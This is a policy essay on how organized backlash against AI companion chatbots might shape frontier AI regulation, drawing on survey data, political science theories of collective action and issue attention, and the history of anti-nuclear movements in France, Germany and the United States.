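# What Organized Public Backlash Against Consumer AI Predicts for AI Governance

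## AI companions, frontier AI and the ways a backlash can end

An AI companion is a chatbot or device designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. These products became widely used in the first half of the 2020s, and opposition followed quickly. People have defaced companion advertisements, boycotted chatbots, sued their makers and pressed legislators for restrictions. The outcome of this opposition matters beyond companions because some of the same companies also build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and governments are still deciding how tightly to regulate those models.

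In Replika, a typical dedicated companion app, the user chats with a single artificial character, which the company's website calls "The AI companion who cares." Other companions are hardware, like the Friend pendant, which listens to its wearer's day and comments by text message. ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant, becomes a companion when somebody confides in it. Consumers can also get angry about losing a companion. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, recounts how users who had grown attached to the GPT-4o model protested when OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT in August 2025, and how OpenAI then brought it back for paying customers.

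The boundary between companion products and general chatbots is weak. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites British government research in which only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. The commission concluded that lawmakers should not treat companions as a separate category. But the study also cites evidence for treating them separately. In a test of responses to adolescent mental health emergencies, general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22% of the time.

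### How many people use them

Published figures run from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers. Much of that gap comes from what the pollsters counted.

The most careful numbers for adults come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. They found that 49% used chatbots and 10% used them for emotional support or advice, including one in five adults under 30. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% used them for companionship. The emotional support and companionship groups may overlap, so adding their shares could overstate the total.

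*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that a much larger share, 27% of American adults who use the internet, have social or emotional interactions with AI. But the qualifying uses include amusing oneself, as well as romantic chat and seeking company when lonely. About a third of the 27% considered their AI a friend, or roughly 9% of adults online, which is not far from Pew's figure for emotional support.

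The much-quoted 72% figure for teenagers needs the same care, because it includes anyone who had tried an AI companion even once. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. In the same survey, 52% used a companion at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. Respondents were told that ChatGPT or Claude counted if they used it as a companion. When asked how they used or saw these products, 46% chose "a tool or program", while 33% reported some social purpose, which could be as modest as practicing conversation.

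Pew asked more narrowly and got lower numbers. Its report *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots in the fall of 2025, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 whether they had ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Of those who used AI, 37% had, or a little under a third of all children that age. Results abroad are similar. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom used AI as a companion.

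About one American adult in ten probably uses AI for emotional support. Among teenagers, the share is probably between one in eight and one in three, depending on how personal the use has to be to count.

### Discomfort, backlash and what turns one into the other

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. They found that 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt lonely people who turn to them, 19% thought they do more to help, and 27% were unsure. Adults under 30 were the most negative, at 49%, but they are also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, so disapproval evidently does not keep an age group from using them.

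Such findings measure diffuse discomfort, in which many people dislike a technology but no one has yet organized that dislike into demands. Organized backlash has organizers, a target and a demand, which participants pursue through protests, boycotts, lawsuits, lobbying or votes. Public Citizen's 2024 call for OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT's flirtatious-sounding voice mode meets that definition. So does the campaign for a law banning AI companions for minors, which Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) announced alongside the survey results. A poll can show how large an audience such campaigners might find, but not whether anyone will campaign.

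Most polls also don't measure how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which political scientists call salience. Someone may tell a pollster that chatbots harm lonely people and then vote entirely on taxes. Pew's 39% measures only opinion, so a legislator can learn little from it about whether inaction will lose votes.

Salience can jump after a trigger event, such as an accident, death or scandal, that turns existing concern into pressure for action. The best-known case is the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app. His family sued the company. By the time of its report, Public Citizen had collected eleven cases of suicide that families or others attribute to companions and similar products. JCOTS found little evidence so far to settle whether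 chatbots raise the risk of such deaths across the population. Legislators acted without waiting for an answer, and JCOTS itself recommended new legislation, arguing that some users had suffered extreme harm and that voluntary commitments had failed to prevent such harm on social media.

### Four outcomes

A backlash can end in regulation, stigma, market rejection or acceptance. Each outcome leaves different evidence, and observers can easily mistake an early sign for the outcome.

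Regulation means binding rules on what companies may sell, to whom and with what safeguards. The best evidence of it is a law in force, or a court or agency order that a company must obey. Bills are poor evidence, since American states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026 but only 16 states had passed one by the end of July. Company promises are even weaker evidence because companies can withdraw them.

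Stigma is social disapproval of the people who use a technology, regardless of whether that use is legal. Its signs are that users hide what they do and acquaintances think less of them for it. Stigma around chatbots in general looks mild. According to Gottfried and colleagues, fewer than one in five Americans who do not use chatbots gave fear of judgment as a reason. That question did not cover having an artificial girlfriend, which may well carry more stigma.

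Market rejection occurs when buyers or retailers refuse a product that is still legal, so that its sales or active users fall and stay down, or shops and app stores stop carrying it. A one-month drop after a boycott does not count. Companion apps showed no sign of rejection in 2025, when the analytics firm Appfigures counted at least 337 earning revenue, more than a third of them released that year.

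A backlash ends in acceptance when opposition fades and use becomes ordinary. Heavy use alone is weak evidence of acceptance while lawsuits and restrictive bills are still increasing, as they are for AI companions.

These outcomes can coincide. Most countries regulate alcohol, and most of their adults accept it. A law may even calm a dispute enough for people to accept the product. The same technology can also fare differently from place to place. Among young people in the Gallup study who had an AI companion, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of Poles did. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) contrasts California, which had just required companion operators to adopt suicide-prevention protocols, with the European Union, whose rules on emotion recognition applied to biometric data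 and so did not cover typed conversation. Outcomes also differ by age within a single country. Ten of the state laws that JCOTS reviewed contain provisions specifically for minors. Companions will quite possibly end up off limits to children and unremarkable among adults.

### Frontier AI and the rules proposed for it

What counts as frontier AI keeps changing, and a model that qualified in 2023 would be unremarkable today. The public uses frontier models, or versions of them, through products like ChatGPT, but much of what worries safety researchers happens out of public view, while a company is training a model, testing it or using it internally. The feared harms are also on a different scale from those of AI companions: help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a system that its developers can no longer control.

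Frontier safety measures are rules meant to prevent catastrophic harm of this kind. They form a rough ladder, here from mildest to strictest.

| Measure | What it requires | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers tell an authority about serious failures and near misses | Developers' staff, and their lawyers, since a report can become evidence |
| Testing before release | Developers check a model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it | Developers, in money and in weeks of delay |
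| Outside audits | Independent experts examine the model and the developer's safety claims | Developers, who give up some secrecy, and a small pool of qualified auditors |
| Power to block a release | An authority can forbid a model that fails a standard | Developers and waiting customers, and officials who must defend each refusal |
| Pause | Developers stop building models above some level of capability | Every frontier developer, its investors and suppliers, and any country that fears a rival will not stop |

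The rules are ordered by how much each limits a developer's freedom to build and release. Ranking them by cost could produce a different order, because a demanding audit every few months might well be more expensive than a veto that officials never use. The rules are also far apart politically, so support for incident reporting is weak evidence of support for a pause.

In the United States, whether a state-level victory lasts depends on preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. An executive order cannot void a state statute, but it can signal what an administration wants Congress and the courts to do. The White House has used one to discourage states from passing onerous AI laws, with an exemption for child safety protections. According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors because of that exemption. A federal statute with the same exemption could preempt state rules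 for frontier AI while preserving state laws that protect children who use AI companions.

### The inference and where it could break

Resistance to a consumer product might help predict the prospects of rules for AI systems that most people never see. The inference to be tested has some initial plausibility. When Pew asked Americans what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand, while about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all offer chatbots that users can treat as companions and also develop large general-purpose models, so someone angry about a chatbot may be ready to support other restrictions on the company behind it. Spillover is the carrying over of concern or political support from one AI issue to another, and the inference has little support without it.

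The backlash against AI companions could fail to bring about rules for frontier AI because the harms differ. The alleged victims of companions are identifiable people whose parents can testify before a committee, while a frontier AI catastrophe is mostly a forecast. The remedies differ too. Legislators can require age checks, reminders that the user is talking to a machine, and suicide-prevention protocols without requiring anyone to test whether a model can assist in a biological attack.

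The comparison could also fail because the companies opposing restrictions differ. Appfigures projected that all companion apps together would earn a little over $120 million by the end of 2025, which does not buy much political protection. Frontier developers have far more money, and they can argue that restrictions would hand the lead to a foreign rival. Nobody makes that argument with much conviction about companion apps. But the difference shrinks when a companion law is written broadly enough to cover ChatGPT, because that brings OpenAI into the fight.

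The remaining weak point is that frontier AI is less salient to voters than AI companions are. Parents can find a companion on a child's phone, and a third of young people in the Gallup study had used one. Few voters will read a safety test of an unreleased model or notice if a developer skips it. They may favor frontier rules by a wide margin in polls and still never punish a politician who votes against those rules.

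## Theories of how discontent becomes policy

Politicians can reject a popular rule and lose few votes over it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on interest groups, reports that about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favor stronger background checks on buyers at gun shows, yet Congress has defeated the proposal several times. Public opinion alone therefore can't explain how discontent becomes policy. The main theories cover different parts of the process, from who organizes to how a new law affects demand for further law. They were originally about tariffs, riots, pollution and military budgets, so the predictions for AI companions and frontier AI are extensions of the original arguments.

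### Who organizes

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of why large groups often fail to organize in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would save 100 million households $2 each and cost five companies $40 million each. Both sides have $200 million at stake. But a household that spends an evening campaigning gives up more than $2 worth of time, barely changes the odds, and would get the saving anyway if others won it. It does better to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Each company has $40 million to lose and only four others to organize with, so the companies hire lobbyists while the households do nothing. Olson thought large groups overcome this problem mainly by compelling members to pay or by offering them something that outsiders can't get.

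The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider noticed the same imbalance in American tariff politics decades earlier. *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, quotes his remark that "equal stakes do not produce equal pressures." A companion post, *People are People*, extends the argument to occupational licensing and to the rules that protect liquor wholesalers in many US states.

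Some parents worried about AI companions differ from Olson's households, because a family that has lost a child has reason enough to sue or testify whatever anyone else does. Common Sense Media and Public Citizen also had staff and donors before AI companions existed, so nobody had to build a campaign from nothing. Since the makers of dedicated companion apps have little money for lobbying, Olson's logic predicts laws that bind those apps but are weaker where they cover OpenAI or Meta.

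The prediction is bleaker for frontier AI because a handful of developers would bear the cost of strict rules, while the beneficiaries are the people who would otherwise suffer in a future catastrophe. The Princeton chapter makes the same point about future victims of gun violence, who cannot organize because they do not yet know who they are. But Olson allowed that one member of a group may value the goal enough to pay for it alone. A rich donor who fears an AI catastrophe could do that, but the campaign would then depend on very few people.

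James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, doubted that concentrated interests always win. He edited *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book on nine regulatory programs, and thought it much too crude to say that industries simply capture their regulators. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book, explains that Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by who bears a policy's costs and who gets its benefits. The examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching slide.

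| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: two organized sides fight, as over telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must act for an unorganized public, as in closing tax loopholes |
| **Costs spread widely** | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and few others notice, as with river and harbor projects | Majoritarian politics: neither side organizes much, as with increases in welfare |

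Companion laws and frontier safety measures both fall mainly under entrepreneurial politics, where Olson would expect them to fail. Wilson thought such policies could pass if a skilled advocate, inside or outside government, used a scandal to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the usual example. On Wilson's account, companion laws are again more likely to pass, because their advocates can point to particular deaths, but frontier rules have a better chance than on Olson's.

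DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked how Wilson's scheme applies when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. This problem matters a good deal for frontier AI. People who consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely will see almost no benefit in preventing one. Developers can also argue that strict testing would harm everybody, by delaying medicines or losing a lead over China, and so try to turn an entrepreneurial fight into a majoritarian one. The Princeton chapter drops Wilson's categories for a similar reason: politics decides who bears the costs. It looks instead at which sides have organized, meaning they have a practical program and can reward or punish politicians. Anger alone doesn't meet that standard. The chapter's example is Occupy Wall Street, which filled a Manhattan park in 2011 but never agreed on a program and, in the chapter's judgment, changed no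 policy.

### How participation spreads

Olson explains why most people stay home, but he says less about why people who stayed home last year protest this year. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter offered an explanation based on differences in people's thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Thresholds matter wherever the risk of acting depends on how many others act. A rioter in a large riot, for example, is less likely to be arrested than one alone.

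Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 then joins. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to act after seeing only one rioter. The riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, a change too small for an opinion poll to detect.

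In symbols, let *r(t)* be the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

and the crowd stops growing when *F(r) = r*. The original crowd does not reach that point until everyone has joined. The altered crowd reaches it at 1%.

Granovetter found the same result with a less tidy arrangement, in which thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When people differ only moderately, about six of the 100 end up joining. Once the standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ, passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. People are just as reluctant on average, but the crowd now includes enough unusually willing people to get the others to join.

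Chance also affects whether a riot grows. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a large city with the original even spread of thresholds, 37% of them will contain no instigator. Another 14% will contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. About half the crowds therefore produce no riot or a single rioter, while others from the same population may grow much larger. Personal ties can also change the outcome. Granovetter describes a man who will join once half the crowd has. Only 48 of 100 have joined, but they include 15 of his 20 friends, and he gives friends double weight. He therefore counts the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

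Average opinion, then, does not determine whether a protest spreads. The 39% of Americans who told Pew that chatbots mostly hurt lonely people could include ten people willing to start a protest or ten thousand. Two states with identical polls could therefore see very different protests, and it would be wrong to attribute the difference to local attitudes. Macy and Evtushenko write in a later paper on the model that Granovetter shifted attention from the average level of interest in collective action to its distribution.

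The model is hard to use for forecasting because nobody can measure people's thresholds in advance, and Granovetter did not try to explain where they come from. It also fits public warnings by engineers at frontier developers better than private boycotts. An engineer thinking of signing cares a great deal how many others have signed, since the first few signatories are the easiest to punish, whereas someone who deletes a chatbot in private takes no risk and may not care how many others have done so. Dissent among engineers may therefore look negligible until many of them sign at once.

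### When governments pay attention

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out to explain why some dangers that experts rate as minor cause an uproar while larger ones are ignored. It describes news media, scientists, agencies, activists and circles of friends as "amplification stations", which receive information about a risk and pass it on with more emphasis, less emphasis or a new meaning. Concern about a risk grows when coverage is heavy, experts argue in public, the details are dramatic, and the subject already has frightening associations. Kasperson and colleagues thought the public paid too little attention to indoor radon and smoking, which had none of this drama.

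Public alarm about an accident depends largely on what the accident seems to reveal, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may cause far more alarm if people conclude that nobody understands the danger or has it under control. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager has high signal value for the same reason, as would an AI system that briefly escaped its developer's control, even if it did no damage.

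Amplified concern can spread to other firms and other technologies. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers welcomed their rival's trouble until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, dropped by more than 25%. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant may even have raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a scandal at one companion company would hurt its competitors first and perhaps frontier developers later. This prediction is tentative, since Kasperson and colleagues only suggest that concern spread to other technologies, and they call their own framework fledgling.

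The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises a basic criticism of the social amplification of risk framework by asking whether the coverage or the danger is being amplified. People who call a wave of alarm a moral panic mean that the coverage exaggerates the danger. Kasperson and colleagues avoid that charge by denying that there is a "true" risk apart from the social response to it. This makes the framework hard to refute, since an analyst can label almost any reaction amplified or attenuated after the event. The useful part of the framework is its narrower claim that unfamiliar accidents cause more alarm than familiar ones of the same size.

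In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public concern about most domestic issues in America rises and fades in five stages. First, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that a solution is near. Third, people realize how much they would have to give up for a real solution, often because the arrangement that causes the harm also benefits millions. Fourth, interest declines as people grow discouraged, threatened or bored. Fifth, the issue enters a long period of reduced attention, with occasional revivals.

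Downs thought three traits made an issue likely to follow this path: only a minority suffers, usually under 15% of the population; the harm comes from something that benefits a majority or a powerful minority; and the subject is not exciting, or no longer is. AI companions fit well, since only about a tenth of American adults use chatbots for emotional support and most of them will never be seriously harmed. Frontier AI fits less well because a catastrophe could harm everyone. But until one happens hardly anyone suffers, and repeated warnings may become boring.

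The two cases also differ at the stage when people realize how much a policy would burden them. Companion rules such as age checks and suicide-prevention protocols place little burden on most adults, so legislators can pass them while the public is still alarmed. A pause in frontier development would impose a far greater burden, and its opponents would have good reason to point this out. The burden of incident reporting would be much closer to that of the companion rules.

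A short backlash can leave permanent regulation behind. In Downs's account, the programs and offices that governments create when attention peaks usually survive after it fades, as the Office of Economic Opportunity did after Americans lost interest in the War on Poverty. In a rival view, attention need not fade. *a linear approach to issue attention* (2013), a post on a course blog, contrasts Downs with the political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone, who studied how governments come to regulate private habits. Their sequence includes social disapproval, evidence of danger, attacks on users and then on the industry, interest-group action and a mass movement. On tobacco, the result was extensive government action. If AI companions follow tobacco, stigma should come early and help bring about regulation.

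An issue that has attention still needs a workable proposal. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that flow mostly independently: problems that officials have noticed; policies that specialists have drafted and refined, often for years; and politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly. A rising indicator alone may not open it. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, an open textbook chapter, cites foreclosures before 2008 and opioid deaths as indicators that did draw policymakers' attention, but adds that policymakers ignore many such changes.

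Policy entrepreneurs join the streams. *A primer on policy entrepreneurs* (Luetjens, 2017) describes them as energetic people who promote significant policy change in and around government. They resemble the advocates in Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, but they also keep a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that legislators who act after a chatbot death will pass whatever somebody has already drafted, even if it fits the harm poorly. The theory also allows for spillover without a change in public opinion. Kingdon observed that a success in one policy area can open a window in a neighboring one, because it sets a precedent and leaves a coalition looking for its next cause. For example, the staff who wrote a bill on companion chatbots could next write one on frontier AI.

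The theory's flexibility is also a weakness. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply it superficially, because its metaphor suits almost any case. After a law has passed, it is easy to find a window that explains it. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to identify the trigger event and the available drafts before the outcome is known, then track which bills advance.

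### What a law does to the demand for more

Campaigners often hope that a modest law will be a first step. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, gave a reason to doubt it. A thermostat calls for heat only while the room is colder than its setting. In the same way, Wlezien argued, the public's demand for more policy depends on the gap between what it wants and what it has:

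*R = P\* − P*

Here *P\** is the level of policy people prefer, *P* is the actual level, and *R* is the relative preference, or how much more or less policy people want. Pollsters usually ask whether the government should do more, which measures *R*.

Suppose the strictness of AI rules is scored from 0 to 10. The public wants a 6 (*P\**) and the law stands at 2, so *R*, the demand for stricter rules, is 4. If legislators then raise the law to 5, *R* drops to 1, even though people like chatbots no more than before. If they had raised it to 7, *R* would be −1 and people would want some of the rules removed. Only a rise in *P\**, perhaps after another death, would restore the earlier demand.

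Wlezien tested whether American opinion about federal spending responded to changes in that spending from 1977 to 1991. The response was strong for defense. When Congress raised military appropriations by 1% after inflation, the share of people saying "too little" minus the share saying "too much" fell by about 2.7 points, after controlling for changes in hostility toward the Soviet Union. With the partial exception of welfare, opinion on each social program did not reliably follow that program's own budget. It responded weakly to total social spending, by about 0.18 points for each 1%. Wlezien's explanation was that people heard Reagan had cut "social programs" but seldom learned which ones.

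That detail could matter a great deal for frontier AI. If voters think of AI regulation as one bundle, a well-publicized companion law, even a weak one, could reduce demand for testing frontier models, although the law does nothing about testing. In the Niskanen Center interview *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Wlezien and his coauthor Stuart Soroka explain that people learn the direction of policy from television and newspapers, and headlines seldom convey how strict a statute is. Wlezien also found that concerns can compete. When fear of the Soviet Union raised the preferred level of defense spending, support for social spending fell.

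The evidence is limited because budgets are measured in dollars and change every year, whereas AI laws are hard to compare. Wlezien also expected the effect only where policy is clear and salient. Frontier safety measures are currently neither, so most voters might not notice if a frontier law passed.

David Collingridge described a further problem, that of timing, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, which makes it hard to change. Governments that wait for evidence of harm from frontier AI could be waiting for a catastrophe.

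### Where the predictions part

The issue-attention and thermostatic models both imply that the public will be quieter after a law passes, so a decline then cannot show which model is right. States that fail to legislate offer a better test. Downs would expect interest to fade there too, as people get bored or see how much a solution would require, whereas Wlezien would expect the demand for rules to last because policy has not changed. Both could be right, since Downs wrote about how much attention people pay to an issue and Wlezien about what policy they want, so a pollster would have to ask about each separately.

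The theories conflict more sharply over spillover. Social amplification implies that anger about AI companions will raise concern about other AI, while the thermostatic model implies that passing a law on companions will lower demand for other AI rules. Timing can distinguish the two effects. If both mechanisms operate, support for frontier safety measures should rise between a companion scandal and the resulting law, then fall once people hear about the law. Spillover as Kingdon describes it could continue after public support falls, because it depends on legislators and advocates rather than on public opinion.

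Olson and Wilson disagree about whether an organized industry can lose to an unorganized public. Wilson's view would gain support from a law that costs large developers a lot of money, particularly if they had opposed it together. If they helped write the law, or it only requires what they already do, it would be equally consistent with Olson's view.

| Theory | Prediction for AI companions | Prediction for frontier AI | Evidence against it |
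|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Laws bind small apps and weaken when they reach large chatbot makers | Developers block or dilute costly rules despite favorable polls | Costly rules pass against united industry opposition |
| Four kinds of politics | Laws follow an advocate's use of a scandal | Costly rules need the same and pass less often | Costly rules pass without an advocate or a scandal |
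| Thresholds | Protests differ greatly in size where opinion is alike | Public dissent by staff comes in bursts | Turnout closely follows average disapproval |
| Social amplification | One company's scandal hurts its rivals | A small, strange accident alarms people more than a large, familiar one | Concern stays with the product involved |
| Issue-attention cycle | Attention fades within a few years, but laws and offices remain | Attention fades as the cost of strict rules becomes clear | Attention keeps growing for years without new events |
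| Policy windows | Laws passed after a death resemble earlier drafts | Measures already drafted pass first, whatever the trigger event | Laws pass at a steady pace, regardless of events and elections |
| Thermostat | Demand for more rules drops after a publicized law and holds where none passes | Demand drops after companion laws too, if voters see AI rules as one bundle | Demand holds or grows after a publicized law, with no new scandal |

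## How opposition restricted nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops are two of the clearest cases in which organized opposition helped restrict a technology. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Both technologies also faced other pressures. Reactors were becoming more expensive while growth in demand for electricity slowed, and GM food reached Europe during a scandal about beef. The best way to estimate what opponents achieved is to compare places where similar opposition had different results.

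### Similar protests, different results

France, West Germany and the United States all had ambitious nuclear programs in the early 1970s, and large movements soon opposed the programs in all three countries. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) reports that support for nuclear power in France fell from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978. The best-known French protest took place in July 1977 at Creys-Malville, the site of an experimental reactor, and drew 40,000 to 60,000 people, according to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*. Protesters fought with police, and one person died and about 100 were injured. The government built the reactor anyway and barely changed its wider program, which came to supply more than three-quarters of the country's electricity.

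West German opponents started later and achieved more. In early 1975, a few hundred people occupied the building site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border. Police cleared the site, but several thousand people came back and occupied it for most of the year, until the state government and the builder agreed to a pause. According to *Generating post-modernity* (2021), a history of the French and German protests, the state's premier, Hans Filbinger, warned that without Wyhl the lights would start going out by the end of the decade. The plant was never built, and the blackouts he predicted did not happen.

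In 1977, German courts halted construction at four other sites. A 1976 amendment required builders to take every safety precaution that science and technology allowed, a standard so vague that judges had to decide what was safe enough. Officials could let building continue during a lawsuit if the public interest required it, but in the Brokdorf case the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians contradicted one another about it. France had no nuclear energy law of this kind, so opponents could complain of little besides procedural errors, and the courts dismissed many of their suits. *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, a comparison of anti-nuclear litigation in the 1970s, found considerable litigation in all three countries, so a lack of lawsuits cannot explain the French movement's failure.

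Even in West Germany, litigation permanently closed only one plant, Mülheim-Kärlich. Elsewhere it mainly caused delay. Kolb explains that licensing officials took longer over each permit to make it withstand lawsuits, and that activism also led to stricter and more expensive safety requirements. Kolb cites an estimate that, without the delays caused by court orders and changing requirements, German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7.

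### Which political systems gave way

The classic explanation of these differences is that some governments give opponents more openings than others. Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared the three countries and Sweden on how open each political system was to new demands and how able it was to carry out its policies.

| | Open to new demands | Able to carry out policy | How opponents mostly acted | Result |
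|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Through parties, elections and a referendum | After a 1980 referendum, parliament planned to phase out nuclear power by 2010, a deadline it later dropped |
| United States | Yes | No | Through licensing hearings, lawsuits and state ballots | Delay, higher costs and an end to new orders |
| West Germany | No | No | Through site occupations, mass protests and lawsuits | Delay and a smaller program |
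| France | No | Yes | Through mass protests, some of them violent | The program went ahead |

Kitschelt considered the rival explanation that governments protect nuclear power more firmly when they have no strong oil companies to rely on. This fits France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, and both retreated from nuclear power.

Delmas and Heiman use a simple model to explain why American courts could change nuclear policy when French courts could not. If policies are placed on a scale from 0 (friendliest to the industry) to 10 (most hostile), and Congress will overrule anything outside the range from 1 to 3, a court that wants a 7 can get only a 3. During the 1970s, Congress grew more hostile to nuclear power and more divided about it. If the range it would accept shifted to 3 through 8, the same court could get its 7. In France, the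 president and ministries set policy, party discipline kept parliament in line, and the courts had almost no say, so a change in public opinion had little effect.

American states created further obstacles. About half claimed some authority over where reactors could go, and six stopped new ones. State commissions also decided which costs a utility could pass on to its customers. Louisiana's commission judged a $1.4 billion investment in the River Bend reactor imprudent because a coal plant would have been cheaper. Since a reactor took 4 to 16 years to build, a utility had to commit its money long before it knew what the rules would be.

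Four countries are too few to show which of these features mattered most, so Kolb compared 18 rich democracies in the years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Kolb scored each country by the share of its planned reactors that opponents might have prevented. A country that planned ten reactors and ended up with seven would score 30%. Scores were higher where political parties disagreed about nuclear power and where the public was hostile to it. The strength of the protest movement made no significant difference by itself.

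Kolb found that strong protest went with larger nuclear cutbacks in 14 countries if their institutions were also open. Open institutions made no such difference until Kolb excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which gave up on nuclear power before building any plants. Kolb's explanation is that a government without reactors loses little by dropping the idea. A government that has already paid for several will resist, so opponents need courts, referendums or powerful local governments to obstruct its plans. In Switzerland, direct democracy gave citizen groups a way to influence nuclear policy, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Austrian voters narrowly rejected the finished Zwentendorf plant in 1978, by 50.47% to 49.53%.

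Kolb's results have two weaknesses. The score counts a reactor that a utility dropped for lack of demand the same as one that protesters stopped. The protests may also have caused some of the disagreement between the parties, in which case the strength of the movement mattered more than the direct comparison suggests.

### Three Mile Island and the collapse in orders

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows that U.S. reactor orders collapsed several years before a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Many people nonetheless believe that the accident ended reactor building in the United States.

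| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |

According to the same figures, utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year. This is evidence against Delmas and Heiman's view that the decline began around 1971, when environmental groups won a landmark lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland.

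Slowing growth in demand fits the timing better. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, note that American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s and by around 3% after the oil shocks. That slowdown lengthened the time demand took to double from about ten years to more than twenty. Utilities usually want 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35% more, with dozens of reactors still to come. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, making it ruinously expensive to borrow to build a power plant. The industry had also hurt itself by starting construction on some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete.

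The effects of these economic pressures are hard to separate from those of protest. Each year that opponents delayed a plant added interest costs and gave demand another year to fall short of the forecast that had justified building it. This probably left utilities with more unfinished reactors when demand slowed after the oil shocks. France faced the same shocks and its reactors also became more expensive, but it had a state-owned utility and few energy resources of its own, and it kept building. Economic pressure was evidently not enough to stop a government that was determined to continue and that opponents could not obstruct.

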